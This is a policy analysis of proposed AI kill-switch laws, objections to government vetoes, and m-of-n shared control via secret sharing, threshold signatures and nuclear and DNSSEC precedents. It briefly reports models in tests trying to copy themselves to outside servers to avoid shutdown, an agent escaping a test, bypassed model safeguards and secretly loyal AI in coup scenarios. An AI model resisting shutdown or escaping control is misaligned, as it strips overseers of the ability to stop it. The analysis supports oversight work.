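A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to act. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. No judge reviews the decision beforehand, and the bill sets no standard of proof. Anadolu points out that the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the department no access to the company's servers. The company would then have to tell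 its users, as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance by audit or inspection.

The bill sets no maximum length for an order, requires no periodic review and does not say what a company must fix to get its system back. The Secretary could presumably lift an order at any time, and an order that lasted long after the danger had passed might stop being proportionate. But the company would have to raise that argument within the 48 hours it has to petition the Secretary, or the 60 days it has to go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. A company that repaired its model on day 70 would have no procedure under the bill for asking to resume.

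Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to file its petition, and the system stays off while the company waits for an answer. If the Secretary has not answered by noon on the following Monday, the Act treats the silence as a refusal. The company could therefore lose a week's business without getting a reason. The Act does not seem to require the company to petition the Secretary before going to court, so a well-prepared company could file in the D.C. Circuit on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order. Customers who depended on the system would get a notice, but the Act gives them no right to challenge the order.

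Breaking the Act's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and breaking the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that makes the minimum of $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not defy an order for long. One that makes $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to shut down. The stronger threat to such a company is a court order, which the department can ask the Attorney General to seek. The bill also forgives trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

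The Act exempts any non-public information that companies submit from federal and state freedom of information laws. This would make it easier for a company to admit that its model has misbehaved, since competitors and litigants could not request the report. But outsiders could not compare the incidents that led to orders with those that did not, so they might not notice if the department treated one company more harshly than another. Congress would get a report on each order, including the determination behind it, but the Act sets no deadline for that report and does not require its publication.

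### The AI Emergency Button Act and the other bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a competing bill that would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress did not yet understand the technology and that the mandate could cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's objection blocked the faster procedure but did not defeat the bill. Eight days later, Representative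 Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports.

Kennedy's approach avoids giving an official a new power over companies, but it meets only part of the case for a veto. It would ensure that someone could stop the model, but not that a company would be willing to stop it when rivals were still running or when others would bear most of the damage.

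The Kill Switch Act has little time left to get out of committee. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January. Its chances may be better next year, when Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking post, according to Broadband Breakfast. Other drafts would let the government act earlier. The FRONTIER Act, which is mostly about audits, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

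### Who decides, what stops and when

Lawmakers want kill switches, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what and when. Lieu says his bill gives the government "clear authority and process". The bill does make clear who decides, because it names one official. But that official can redefine which companies the Act covers, and also determines whether an incident has occurred, chooses the remedy and rules on the company's petition. No one outside the executive branch has any power over the order until the case reaches the D.C. Circuit, after the system has stopped. Supporters can reply that an emergency leaves no time for a committee, which is a reason to issue the first order quickly, but not a reason to let the same official rule on the petition or to leave the order without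 an end date.

The Act's reach is less certain. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that people can interrupt an AI system at many levels, from a single chip or internet address to a whole data centre, and that different companies control each level. An operator can cut off a criminal who uses its model through an ordinary account, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader interventions by different companies at once.

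The Kill Switch Act is suited to the criminal's account, because its orders go to the company that operates the system. In the sponsors' press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that models in controlled tests have tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. If one succeeded, an order to its developer would not stop the copy. Cutting the power might not work either, even if it were lawful. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup supplies. They conclude that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

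The bill's text differs most from its sponsors' descriptions on when the government can act. Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, describes a power to act on a "credible risk". But the bill requires a finding that an incident "has occurred" before an order can be issued. It mentions credible risk only among the factors the Secretary must consider when writing the rules for companies. If testers found that a released model could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody had yet used it that way, the Secretary would probably have no power to act.

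The office's further claim that the bill deals with both of this summer's episodes is doubtful. In June, the government was reacting to a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and that does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. It began in a test, which the Act excludes, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent escaped. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence covering any system that escapes from a test.

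Klaassen and Frazier's question about timing also applies to the harm an order might do. An order could disrupt the work of a company's customers overnight, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. The clause on emergency orders contains no such requirement, so a hospital's dependence on the model would matter only if the Secretary considered it in deciding whether an order was proportionate.

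## The case against building the veto at all

Congress could fix many of the Kill Switch Act's gaps by amendment, for instance by giving each order an end date. But some critics, including the largest chip maker and a former federal regulator, object to the power itself. They oppose different kinds of veto, so a scheme that satisfies one critic may not satisfy another.

### The Clipper chip and the single point of failure

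Nvidia raised the security objection in an August 2025 company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a kill switch in every chip "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who broke the mechanism once could use it everywhere. The company pointed out that its processors run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI. It cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s, as its main precedent.

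In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip, which the government unveiled in April 1993. Clipper encrypted calls strongly but let government agents decrypt them, an arrangement called *key escrow*. Manufacturers could export Clipper products freely but needed an arms licence to export other strong encryption. The government also promised to buy a large number of AT&T's Clipper devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

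In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) describes how the scheme worked and how he broke it while at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Every call had its own temporary key. The chip encrypted that key with its permanent key, added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short code for detecting errors), and sent the package at the start of the call. Agents who intercepted the package could read the serial number and take it to two escrow agencies, which each held one share of the permanent key. Agents needed both shares to listen. To stop users from leaving the package out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

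But the receiving chip did not know the other chip's permanent key, so it could test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, and Blaze found in 1994 that a user could generate false packages until the chip accepted one, after about that many tries. The call then worked normally, but the government could not decrypt it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, defending a voluntary scheme, replied that June that Clipper had met its "basic design objective" because it offered secure calls and still allowed lawful wiretaps (NIST 1994). But the government could decrypt calls only if users did not cheat. AT&T remained the only company to make a full product with the chip, and by the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules.

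Opponents of chip controls often misdescribe the flaw in the Clipper chip. Nvidia says it could have let malicious parties tamper with the software, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, says it allowed unauthorised access through the back door. Blaze says it let users lock the government out but gave outsiders no way to listen. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will get around a control than that enemies will take it over. Blaze does think takeover was a real danger, because a growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers. He also thinks the market would have rejected Clipper anyway, since software was making encryption almost free. Owners of AI chips have no similarly cheap substitute.

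The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers that a back door is hidden and undocumented, whereas the location checks it supports would be public, run by the chip's owner and unable to affect the chip's work. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's concession that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits the word "optional" from the start of Nvidia's sentence, and checks required by law would not be optional. Still, Nvidia itself now requires foreign neoclouds to run its Fleet Intelligence software.

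This is a good defence of location checks, but little of it applies to an off switch. A government could publish the design of an operating licence, so the mechanism need not be hidden. But it could not leave the owner in control, because a smuggler would then disable the lock, and the lock is meant to affect the chip's work. The Action Fund does not claim otherwise. It quotes a clause saying the Chip Security Act may not be construed as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It calls this a prohibition, but the clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding a switch or another law from requiring one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft as barring features that could disable a chip without due process, which suggests that a switch with due process might be lawful. If the final text keeps the clause the Action Fund quotes,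 Commerce probably could not use the bill's second-stage study to impose an off switch, and Foster would need his separate bill.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that attackers could use such a mechanism to make all American-made chips useless. The likelihood depends on the design. Under Petrie's design, even a thief with the signing key could not cancel a licence already issued. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to keep the authority from signing for longer than the licences last, or find a flaw in the security blocks. A chip that obeyed a stop command would be more dangerous, because one forged order could halt every chip it reached. Dividing the key would make theft harder but would not remove a flaw that every chip shared. The security objection therefore applies to any off switch in hardware, whoever holds the key. It is much weaker against a training licence, or against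 an order to a company that can already stop serving its own model.

### Buyers who fear the switch

Foreign buyers may worry less about hackers than about the American government. Castro's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, criticises two proposals for operating licences, one from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It describes an Indian company that buys 10,000 chips and resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the American government could make the chips useless by refusing further licences, and could do the same to an Indian company that had resold nothing.

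Castro adds that American officials object to this kind of power when others might hold it, and had recently raised concerns that China could remotely disable cars and port cranes in the United States. He expects that even close allies would resent an American-controlled switch, and that the added cost would make American chips less competitive. Castro gives no sales figures, so the strength of his prediction depends on how foreign buyers have responded to existing export controls.

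The Action Fund replies that weak tracking also loses American companies sales. If Washington cannot tell where chips go, it can either tolerate smuggling or block exports to whole regions, and blocked customers turn to Chinese suppliers. The Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Better tracking would let American companies sell more chips to countries that now look risky.

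That reply is persuasive for location checks, which are a small burden on an honest buyer. For an off switch, it works only if buyers would rather have a chip that Washington can stop than no chip. Many probably would now, because China cannot yet make enough chips to meet world demand, as the Action Fund notes. They would have less reason to accept the switch as Chinese output grew.

Castro objects to a switch held by one foreign government. His objection would be much weaker if the buyer's own government held a key required for any shutdown, and it hardly applies to a licensing law for domestic developers. He finds RAND's other idea, a limit on how many chips can work together at full speed, much less controversial, since it would not let anyone turn off a customer's chips.

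### What a licence does to smaller developers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, replied in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). He calls a licence "an act of exclusion" because it bars everyone without one from the business. Broadcasters originally had to serve diversity, competition and fairness in return for their FCC licences, but over time the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the holders' business.

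His other objection is that licences would be easy to evade. When Wheeler ran the FCC, it shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. He argues that open models make "pirate AI" just as easy, since anyone can download and modify one. The two objections are in tension, because if free models are good substitutes, a licence does not exclude anyone from much. Both can be true only if the licence protects the largest companies at the frontier while weaker open models escape it.

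Supporters of licensing can answer the first complaint with a high threshold. A company spending over $1 billion a year on AI research would barely notice the cost of an application, and anyone smaller would be exempt. But officials could lower the threshold later, and some proposals start low, like ControlAI's compute licence for a site with about 100 chips. No threshold would help a large developer that publishes its models' weights, because it could not offer the shutdown procedure that ControlAI would demand.

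Wheeler's evidence comes from one industry, and he acknowledges that airwaves are scarce in a way that open models are not. His objection applies to advance licences no matter who grants them, and requiring several bodies to approve each application would only add to the cost. It applies much less to a shutdown order, which doesn't require companies to get permission to enter the market. He still wants a new federal agency to set standards for what AI may do to people and to enforce them against every provider. Whether licensed companies would capture that agency is a separate question.

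### Permission for what

A licensing system needs a rule for what requires a licence. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that the usual rule, a threshold of training compute, selects the wrong targets. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer before it replies. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

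Ball and Ramakrishnan also show that compute is hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computing counts, and how to treat runs that fail and restart. The hardest case is a licensed model that discovers a way to train with less compute, so that its successor has the same abilities but falls below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle each point, but developers would then have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

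Basing the rule on dangerous behaviour would create a worse incentive, because a company that found such behaviour would bring regulation on itself and so might avoid looking for it. The Kill Switch Act has a similar problem. A company has to report only the incidents it learns about, and it will learn about fewer if it monitors its systems less.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules about how people use AI, the traditional alternative to rules about models, can be more burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected decisions about jobs or services. They argue that, as worded, the bill might have required a small business to prepare both just to advertise a job on social media. Use rules also put the duty on people who cannot tell whether the model is deceiving them.

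They would instead regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The obligations could then cover dangers that rules about models can't, such as the theft of an important algorithm or sabotage by an employee. If a company split itself up to stay under the limit, regulators would apply the kind of common-control test already used in banking.

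A supporter of licensing can accept nearly all of this and license companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan list nuclear-style operating licences among the rules that could be attached to their trigger, and take no position on how strict the rules should be. Their criticism therefore applies to permission for individual models, whether one body grants it or five, but does not rule out a veto over companies. They also admit that if models far behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger. They write that restricting who may own or use such models would pose "serious risks to personal liberty".

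### The switch as a prize

The objections so far assume that the government means well. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar do not assume this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Plotters have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems that others then deploy. A few officials or executives could also gain exclusive access to powerful AI abilities, such as planning cyberattacks or designing weapons.

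The paper does not discuss off switches, but a veto could provide that exclusive access. An official who shut down every leading model except the one the government used would have it without building anything. The Kill Switch Act requires a prior incident, but this would not reliably prevent such a shutdown, because no judge reviews the finding beforehand. Under operating licences, the authority could fail to renew the licences for chips used by an opposition newspaper's cloud provider. Castro quotes CNAS's suggestion that officials could deploy "updates to export regulations" through a software update. CNAS presents this as a benefit because the rules could keep pace with smugglers, but whoever next took over the agency could change the rules for every chip just as quickly.

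The best reply is that if the head of an AI company tried to seize power, an official with a switch could shut down the company's systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, and they want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely. A government prepared to break the law can also send police to a data centre, whether or not Congress has passed a kill switch act. A switch would therefore help plotters in government most at an early stage, while they still needed to appear lawful and could trust only a few people.

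This danger is greatest when one person or agency holds the veto. With several key holders, plotters would have to win over more people, as long as no single official could dismiss and replace all the holders. Opponents can still argue that a later government could rewrite the arrangement, but would find it much harder to add a switch to chips built without one.

### What opponents would build instead

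For dangers that spread beyond the largest companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest "massive societal investment" in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. This *resilience* needs no one to hold a veto, and it would protect a power grid from an open-weight model that no licence or order could reach. But it would take years to build, and it works best against the kinds of attack its builders foresaw.

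Lawmakers could instead require developers to disclose at regular intervals which dangerous abilities they had found and how they had tested for them, appoint a chief risk officer who reported to the board, or hire independent auditors. They could also make developers liable for harm. SB 1047, for example, would have let California's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Congress could keep the Kill Switch Act's duty to report incidents and drop its shutdown orders.

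Opponents of a veto can cite Clipper as a precedent, because the government gave up its back door and the disaster that police had predicted did not happen. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 legal wiretaps in the official count for 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence. They found other ways to get it, usually by reading the unencrypted message on a computer. Those figures predate smartphones that encrypt their contents by default. The comparison with AI is also limited, because an investigator whose wiretap fails can try something else the next week, and a fast-moving AI incident might not allow time for that.

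In the first hours of such an incident, a damages claim is useless and a disclosure rule can only help officials understand what is happening. Without a veto, stopping the system would be up to its operator. Most operators would want to stop it, because an agent that escapes also harms its maker's business. If the operator could not reach the system, an order to shut it down would fail too. A veto would make a difference when the operator could stop the system but refused because it doubted the danger, feared losing customers or was itself using the system to do harm. Without a veto, officials would have to look for another law to use, as they did with export controls in June.

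## The case for dividing the keys among several parties

Sharing the veto under m-of-n control, where at least m of the n key holders must sign, would weaken the objections that depend on a single key holder, such as the danger of a coup and foreign buyers' fear of Washington. A statute can require several signatures on an order. Cryptography can enforce the requirement more strictly, because a chip that needs three valid signatures will not run on two, even if a general orders it.

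### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide a secret, such as a key, into n pieces, called *shares*, so that any m of them can rebuild it, while m − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. This avoids two weaknesses of simply cutting up the key. If two people each get half of a 20-digit code, each has only ten digits left to guess, and losing either half destroys the key.

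The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1 or less. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret and gives each holder one point on it.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer needs a polynomial of degree 2 and picks the other two coefficients at random, say 3 and 2:

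f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 12, and holders 2 to 5 receive 21, 34, 51 and 72, respectively. When holders 1, 2 and 3 pool their shares, only one parabola fits all three points, and its value at zero is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Holders 2, 3 and 4 would get the same answer with different weights, since 6 × 21 − 8 × 34 + 3 × 51 = 7.

Two holders can't do this, because many different parabolas pass through their two points. With ordinary whole numbers, holders 1 and 2 could still work out that the secret is 3 plus twice the last coefficient, so it must be odd. Real schemes prevent this leak by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If the prime is 17, the five shares become 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4, and holders 1 and 2 have no reason to prefer any secret from 0 to 16 over another.

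A three-of-five scheme also withstands loss and theft. If a fire destroyed two shares and a thief copied two of the remaining three, the owner could still recover the secret, but the thief could not.

The dealer can also issue new shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. *How to Share a Secret* recommends doing this often, because a thief cannot combine old shares with new ones. New shares also allow a new official to replace one who leaves. But old shares still work with each other, so three former holders who kept theirs could rebuild the secret.

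### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's scheme, the holders have to rebuild the secret to use it, and whoever controls the computer they use can keep a copy and never need their consent again. A *threshold signature* avoids this. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one without the full private key ever existing in one place.

This is easiest with signatures that use the key only in simple sums. In a Schnorr signature, a widely used type, the signer publishes z = r + c × k, where k is the private key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a number calculated partly from the message. In the example above, k is three times holder 1's share, minus three times holder 2's, plus holder 3's. If c is 2, the three holders' parts of c × k, as remainders after dividing by 17, are 4, 10 and 0. They add up to 14, which is c × k, or 2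 × 7. Each holder adds a random number to hide their part, and a coordinator adds the results to get the signature. The holders can also create the key without a dealer. Each contributes a random number, split into shares, and the key is the total, which nobody ever knows.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a full version with protections that this small example leaves out. The cryptography for dividing an authority's signing key is therefore available now.

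A chip can check a threshold signature the same way it checks an ordinary one, so several holders could divide the authority's key among themselves without adding anything to the chip. Petrie's main design for an off switch uses ECDSA, a signature method whose threshold versions are more complicated than those of some other methods. Petrie mentions a simpler alternative, the *multisignature*, in which the chip would store every holder's public key and count the valid signatures.

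The two methods handle a change of members differently. If the factory builds five public keys into the chip's circuits, replacing a holder who dies or defects means replacing the chips, unless that holder passes on the private key. With threshold signatures, the holders can issue new shares and keep the same public key. However, a multisignature shows who signed, while a FROST signature looks the same whichever three holders made it, so an owner who suspected that holders had secretly licensed a rival would need other evidence of who was responsible.

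### From signatures to training runs

The idea of sharing control over AI predates the proposals about chips. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hypothetical institute that is worried about a rival's risk-taking and gives the rival some control over the institute's own use of a new technology, presumably in return for the same. The simplest version is a computer system that will not run until several people have entered their passwords.

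In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues apply the idea to AI chips, proposing digital votes and vetoes to divide control over the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. Chips would process a large workload only if all the parties had signed it. Within one country, the key holders might include regulators and independent auditors. Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

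Nobody has specified the whole process, but the existing designs suggest how a run could work:

1. The developer writes a description of the run, including its code, the number of chips and the maximum number of operations.
2. Software reduces the description to a short digital fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered the description.
3. Each holder reviews the description and, if satisfied, signs the fingerprint.
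4. The chips check that there are enough signatures and that the code they have loaded matches the fingerprint.
5. When the chips reach the approved number of operations, they stop until the holders sign again.

Step 4 is the hard part, because thousands of chips must together establish that they are doing the approved work. An operating licence is simpler, since it authorises a chip to run without specifying what it runs. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design that could do either, in which a sealed extra processor checks the chip's work against a set of rules. The chip's owner, a group of states, or anyone in between could hold the power to change those rules. Ansari notes that their operating licences could require signatures from all or a majority of a list of governments.

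Several parties could also share control over a finished model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could deploy the model without a decryption key, which they could hold jointly. This would control the model's release but would not stop its developer from misusing it internally. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes another method, *model splitting*, in which each party holds a different portion of the model's parameters and none can run it alone.

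Extra key holders add little safety if they approve runs they don't understand. But some of the information they need is secret, and each extra holder is another person who could leak a company's methods or a state's plans. Sastry and colleagues suggest that developers might use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a verifier may struggle to approve individual workloads without substantial access to the developer's algorithms.

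Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of workload approval as medium and expect it to take two to five years. Ansari puts multi-party control of training runs in the lowest category, speculative, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, what would happen if one did not respond, or how long approval would delay a run. The ratings are compatible because Scher and Thiergart consider a verifier approving work, while Ansari's unanswered questions mostly concern how several parties would do it together. Checking five signatures takes mostly the same technology as checking one, so agreeing on who holds the keys may well take longer than building the chips.

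### How many holders should have to agree

The choice of m, the number of holders who must agree, is a trade-off between acting wrongly and failing to act. Suppose five holders share the power to shut down an AI system and judge each case independently. Each has a one-in-ten chance of voting to shut down a safe system, and the same chance of voting to leave a dangerous one on. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how well such holders would judge.

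A single holder makes each error 10% of the time. If three of five holders must agree, a wrongful shutdown needs at least three mistakes. Exactly three holders can err in ten combinations, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%, for a total of 0.81%. Adding the cases where four or five err brings this to 0.86%. The chance of failing to act is the same. The table gives the results for every threshold, and its last column adds a 5% chance that one power coerces all the holders into voting for a shutdown.

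| Holders who must agree to shut down | Wrongful shutdown | Failure to shut down | Wrongful shutdown with a 5% chance of coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single key holder | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 12.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

If nobody coerces the key holders, a three-of-five rule makes wrongful shutdowns and missed shutdowns each less than a tenth as likely as with a single holder. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates wrongful shutdowns, but the holders would fail to stop a dangerous system four times in ten. The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. A society that thought one missed shutdown could be catastrophic might choose two-of-five and accept more wrongful shutdowns.

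Once coercion is included, a three-of-five scheme produces a wrongful shutdown 5.8% of the time, and nearly all of those shutdowns occur in the coerced cases. Raising the threshold to five hardly helps, and appointing a hundred holders wouldn't help either if the same power could coerce them all. The holders' independence therefore matters more than their number. IETF's *FROST* (2023), an early draft of the signature specification, likewise notes that cryptographic threshold schemes are generally secure only if an attacker corrupts fewer signers than the threshold.

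A power that controls only some of the key holders is still dangerous. If it controlled two of the five, it would need just one of the other three to make a mistake, and the chance of that is 27%.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence about a shutdown order but doesn't need their approval. Congress could amend the act to require their signatures too. This would make honest mistakes rarer, but it would do little more to stop a president determined to misuse the switch, because the president can dismiss all three officials. Also requiring the signature of a federal judge with life tenure would be a stronger safeguard, because the president can't dismiss judges. The president can't dismiss members of Congress either, so Congress would be a more independent second key holder over chip exports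 than another cabinet department.

Holders can also make the same mistake without being coerced. If all five rely on one laboratory's test report, an error in it may mislead them all, and the arithmetic is the same as for coercion. Independent holders therefore need separate evidence as well as separate employers.

### Who gets an off switch and who gets a shield

The table lists the votes needed to shut a system down, but an operating licence requires signatures to keep a chip running. If m of n holders must sign a renewal, any n − m + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing. Under a three-of-five rule, it takes three holders either to renew the licence or to block its renewal.

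If all five must sign, any one of them can cause a shutdown by refusing. So can anyone who bribes or threatens the weakest of the five, or knocks that holder's computers offline for longer than the licences last. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own proposal. Shared control would make it harder for one developer to take a reckless step alone, but it could also give great power to each party that holds a veto, and such vetoes have often blocked desirable projects in other fields.

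*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes protecting against abuse by letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states. Disabling the chip would then require all of them to refuse. If there were five, any one could keep the chip running even if the other four refused. This would reassure the kind of Indian buyer that Castro describes, provided that India was one of the licensing states.

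The shield would also protect a government that was breaking the rules, since it could keep signing licences for its own chips. The 41% failure rate in the table applies only if each holder is trying to judge correctly, but a government protecting its own secret project would refuse every time. A five-of-five rule for shutdown is therefore useful against smugglers and criminals, whom no state is likely to protect, but nearly useless against a participating state.

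The same study also considers how to update the rules that the chips enforce. In its basic version, every major state or bloc must approve a change. This makes it hard to use the rules for one group's political ends, but they can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months, so that nobody can keep using an old one. An approver could therefore refuse to sign the next version until the others made concessions. If it had secretly broken the locks on its own chips, it could let the rules expire and keep its chips running while everyone else's stopped.

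The proposed remedy is to let a majority of approvers extend the current rules without changing them. But with only three approvers, any two would form a majority and could make demands of the third. Allowing a single approver to extend the rules would remove that threat, but a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. One suggestion is to keep each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, though nobody has worked out the details.

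A further safeguard would limit the effect of any refusal by letting chips with lapsed permissions still run small computing jobs and work that the authorities had irrevocably approved. A hospital's image-reading software could then keep running during a political dispute that stopped a large training run. According to the study, these guaranteed uses would be like a bill of rights, but would probably be very difficult to build into early versions.

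### How nuclear weapons divide control

Sastry and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for shared control, and describe *permissive action links* as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a weapon. That description combines two safeguards. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, which allied troops or a rogue commander might otherwise have used. The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to handle or launch a weapon alone.

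Neither safeguard divides the decision. The American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the officers who receive the order check that it is genuine, not that it is wise. Five crews of two officers are responsible for a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and commands from any two crews can launch them all, even if the other three refuse. This two-of-five arrangement suits designers who worry more about a valid order failing than about two crews conspiring.

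The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in England between 1958 and 1963 are a better model for an international veto. A British officer held the key that launched the missile, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch. But both had other nuclear weapons they could use alone, so the two keys restrained only their use of Thor. A shared veto over some of the world's AI chips would likewise restrain only the use of those chips.

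### How volunteers guard the internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect these translations from forgery, and the chain of signatures depends on one *root key*. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), an American non-profit organisation, uses this key in filmed ceremonies four times a year, at guarded sites in California and Virginia.

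Under the arrangements that ICANN introduced in 2010, each site has seven volunteers from different countries, and a ceremony needs at least three of them. The volunteers hold the keys to safe-deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate the signing device. ICANN's staff control the building and the safes, so neither group should be able to sign without the other. Seven more volunteers hold shares that protect the backups, and restoring a backup takes five of them. Each signing device contains the complete private key, so the ceremony divides only the permission to use it. Someone who broke into a device could therefore use the key without the volunteers.

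The signatures from each ceremony cover about three months and then expire, like an operating licence. If the ceremonies stopped, servers that check the signatures would eventually reject genuine answers until their operators turned off the checks. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed the California ceremony by several days. Internet users noticed nothing because the existing signatures were still valid.

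Two months later the pandemic had stopped most travel. Volunteers sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video, and ICANN produced signatures to cover nine months instead of three. This kept the system running, but for one ceremony a single organisation had physical control of almost everything it needed to sign. Designers of shared control over AI would be tempted to allow the same concentration of control in any emergency that kept the holders apart.

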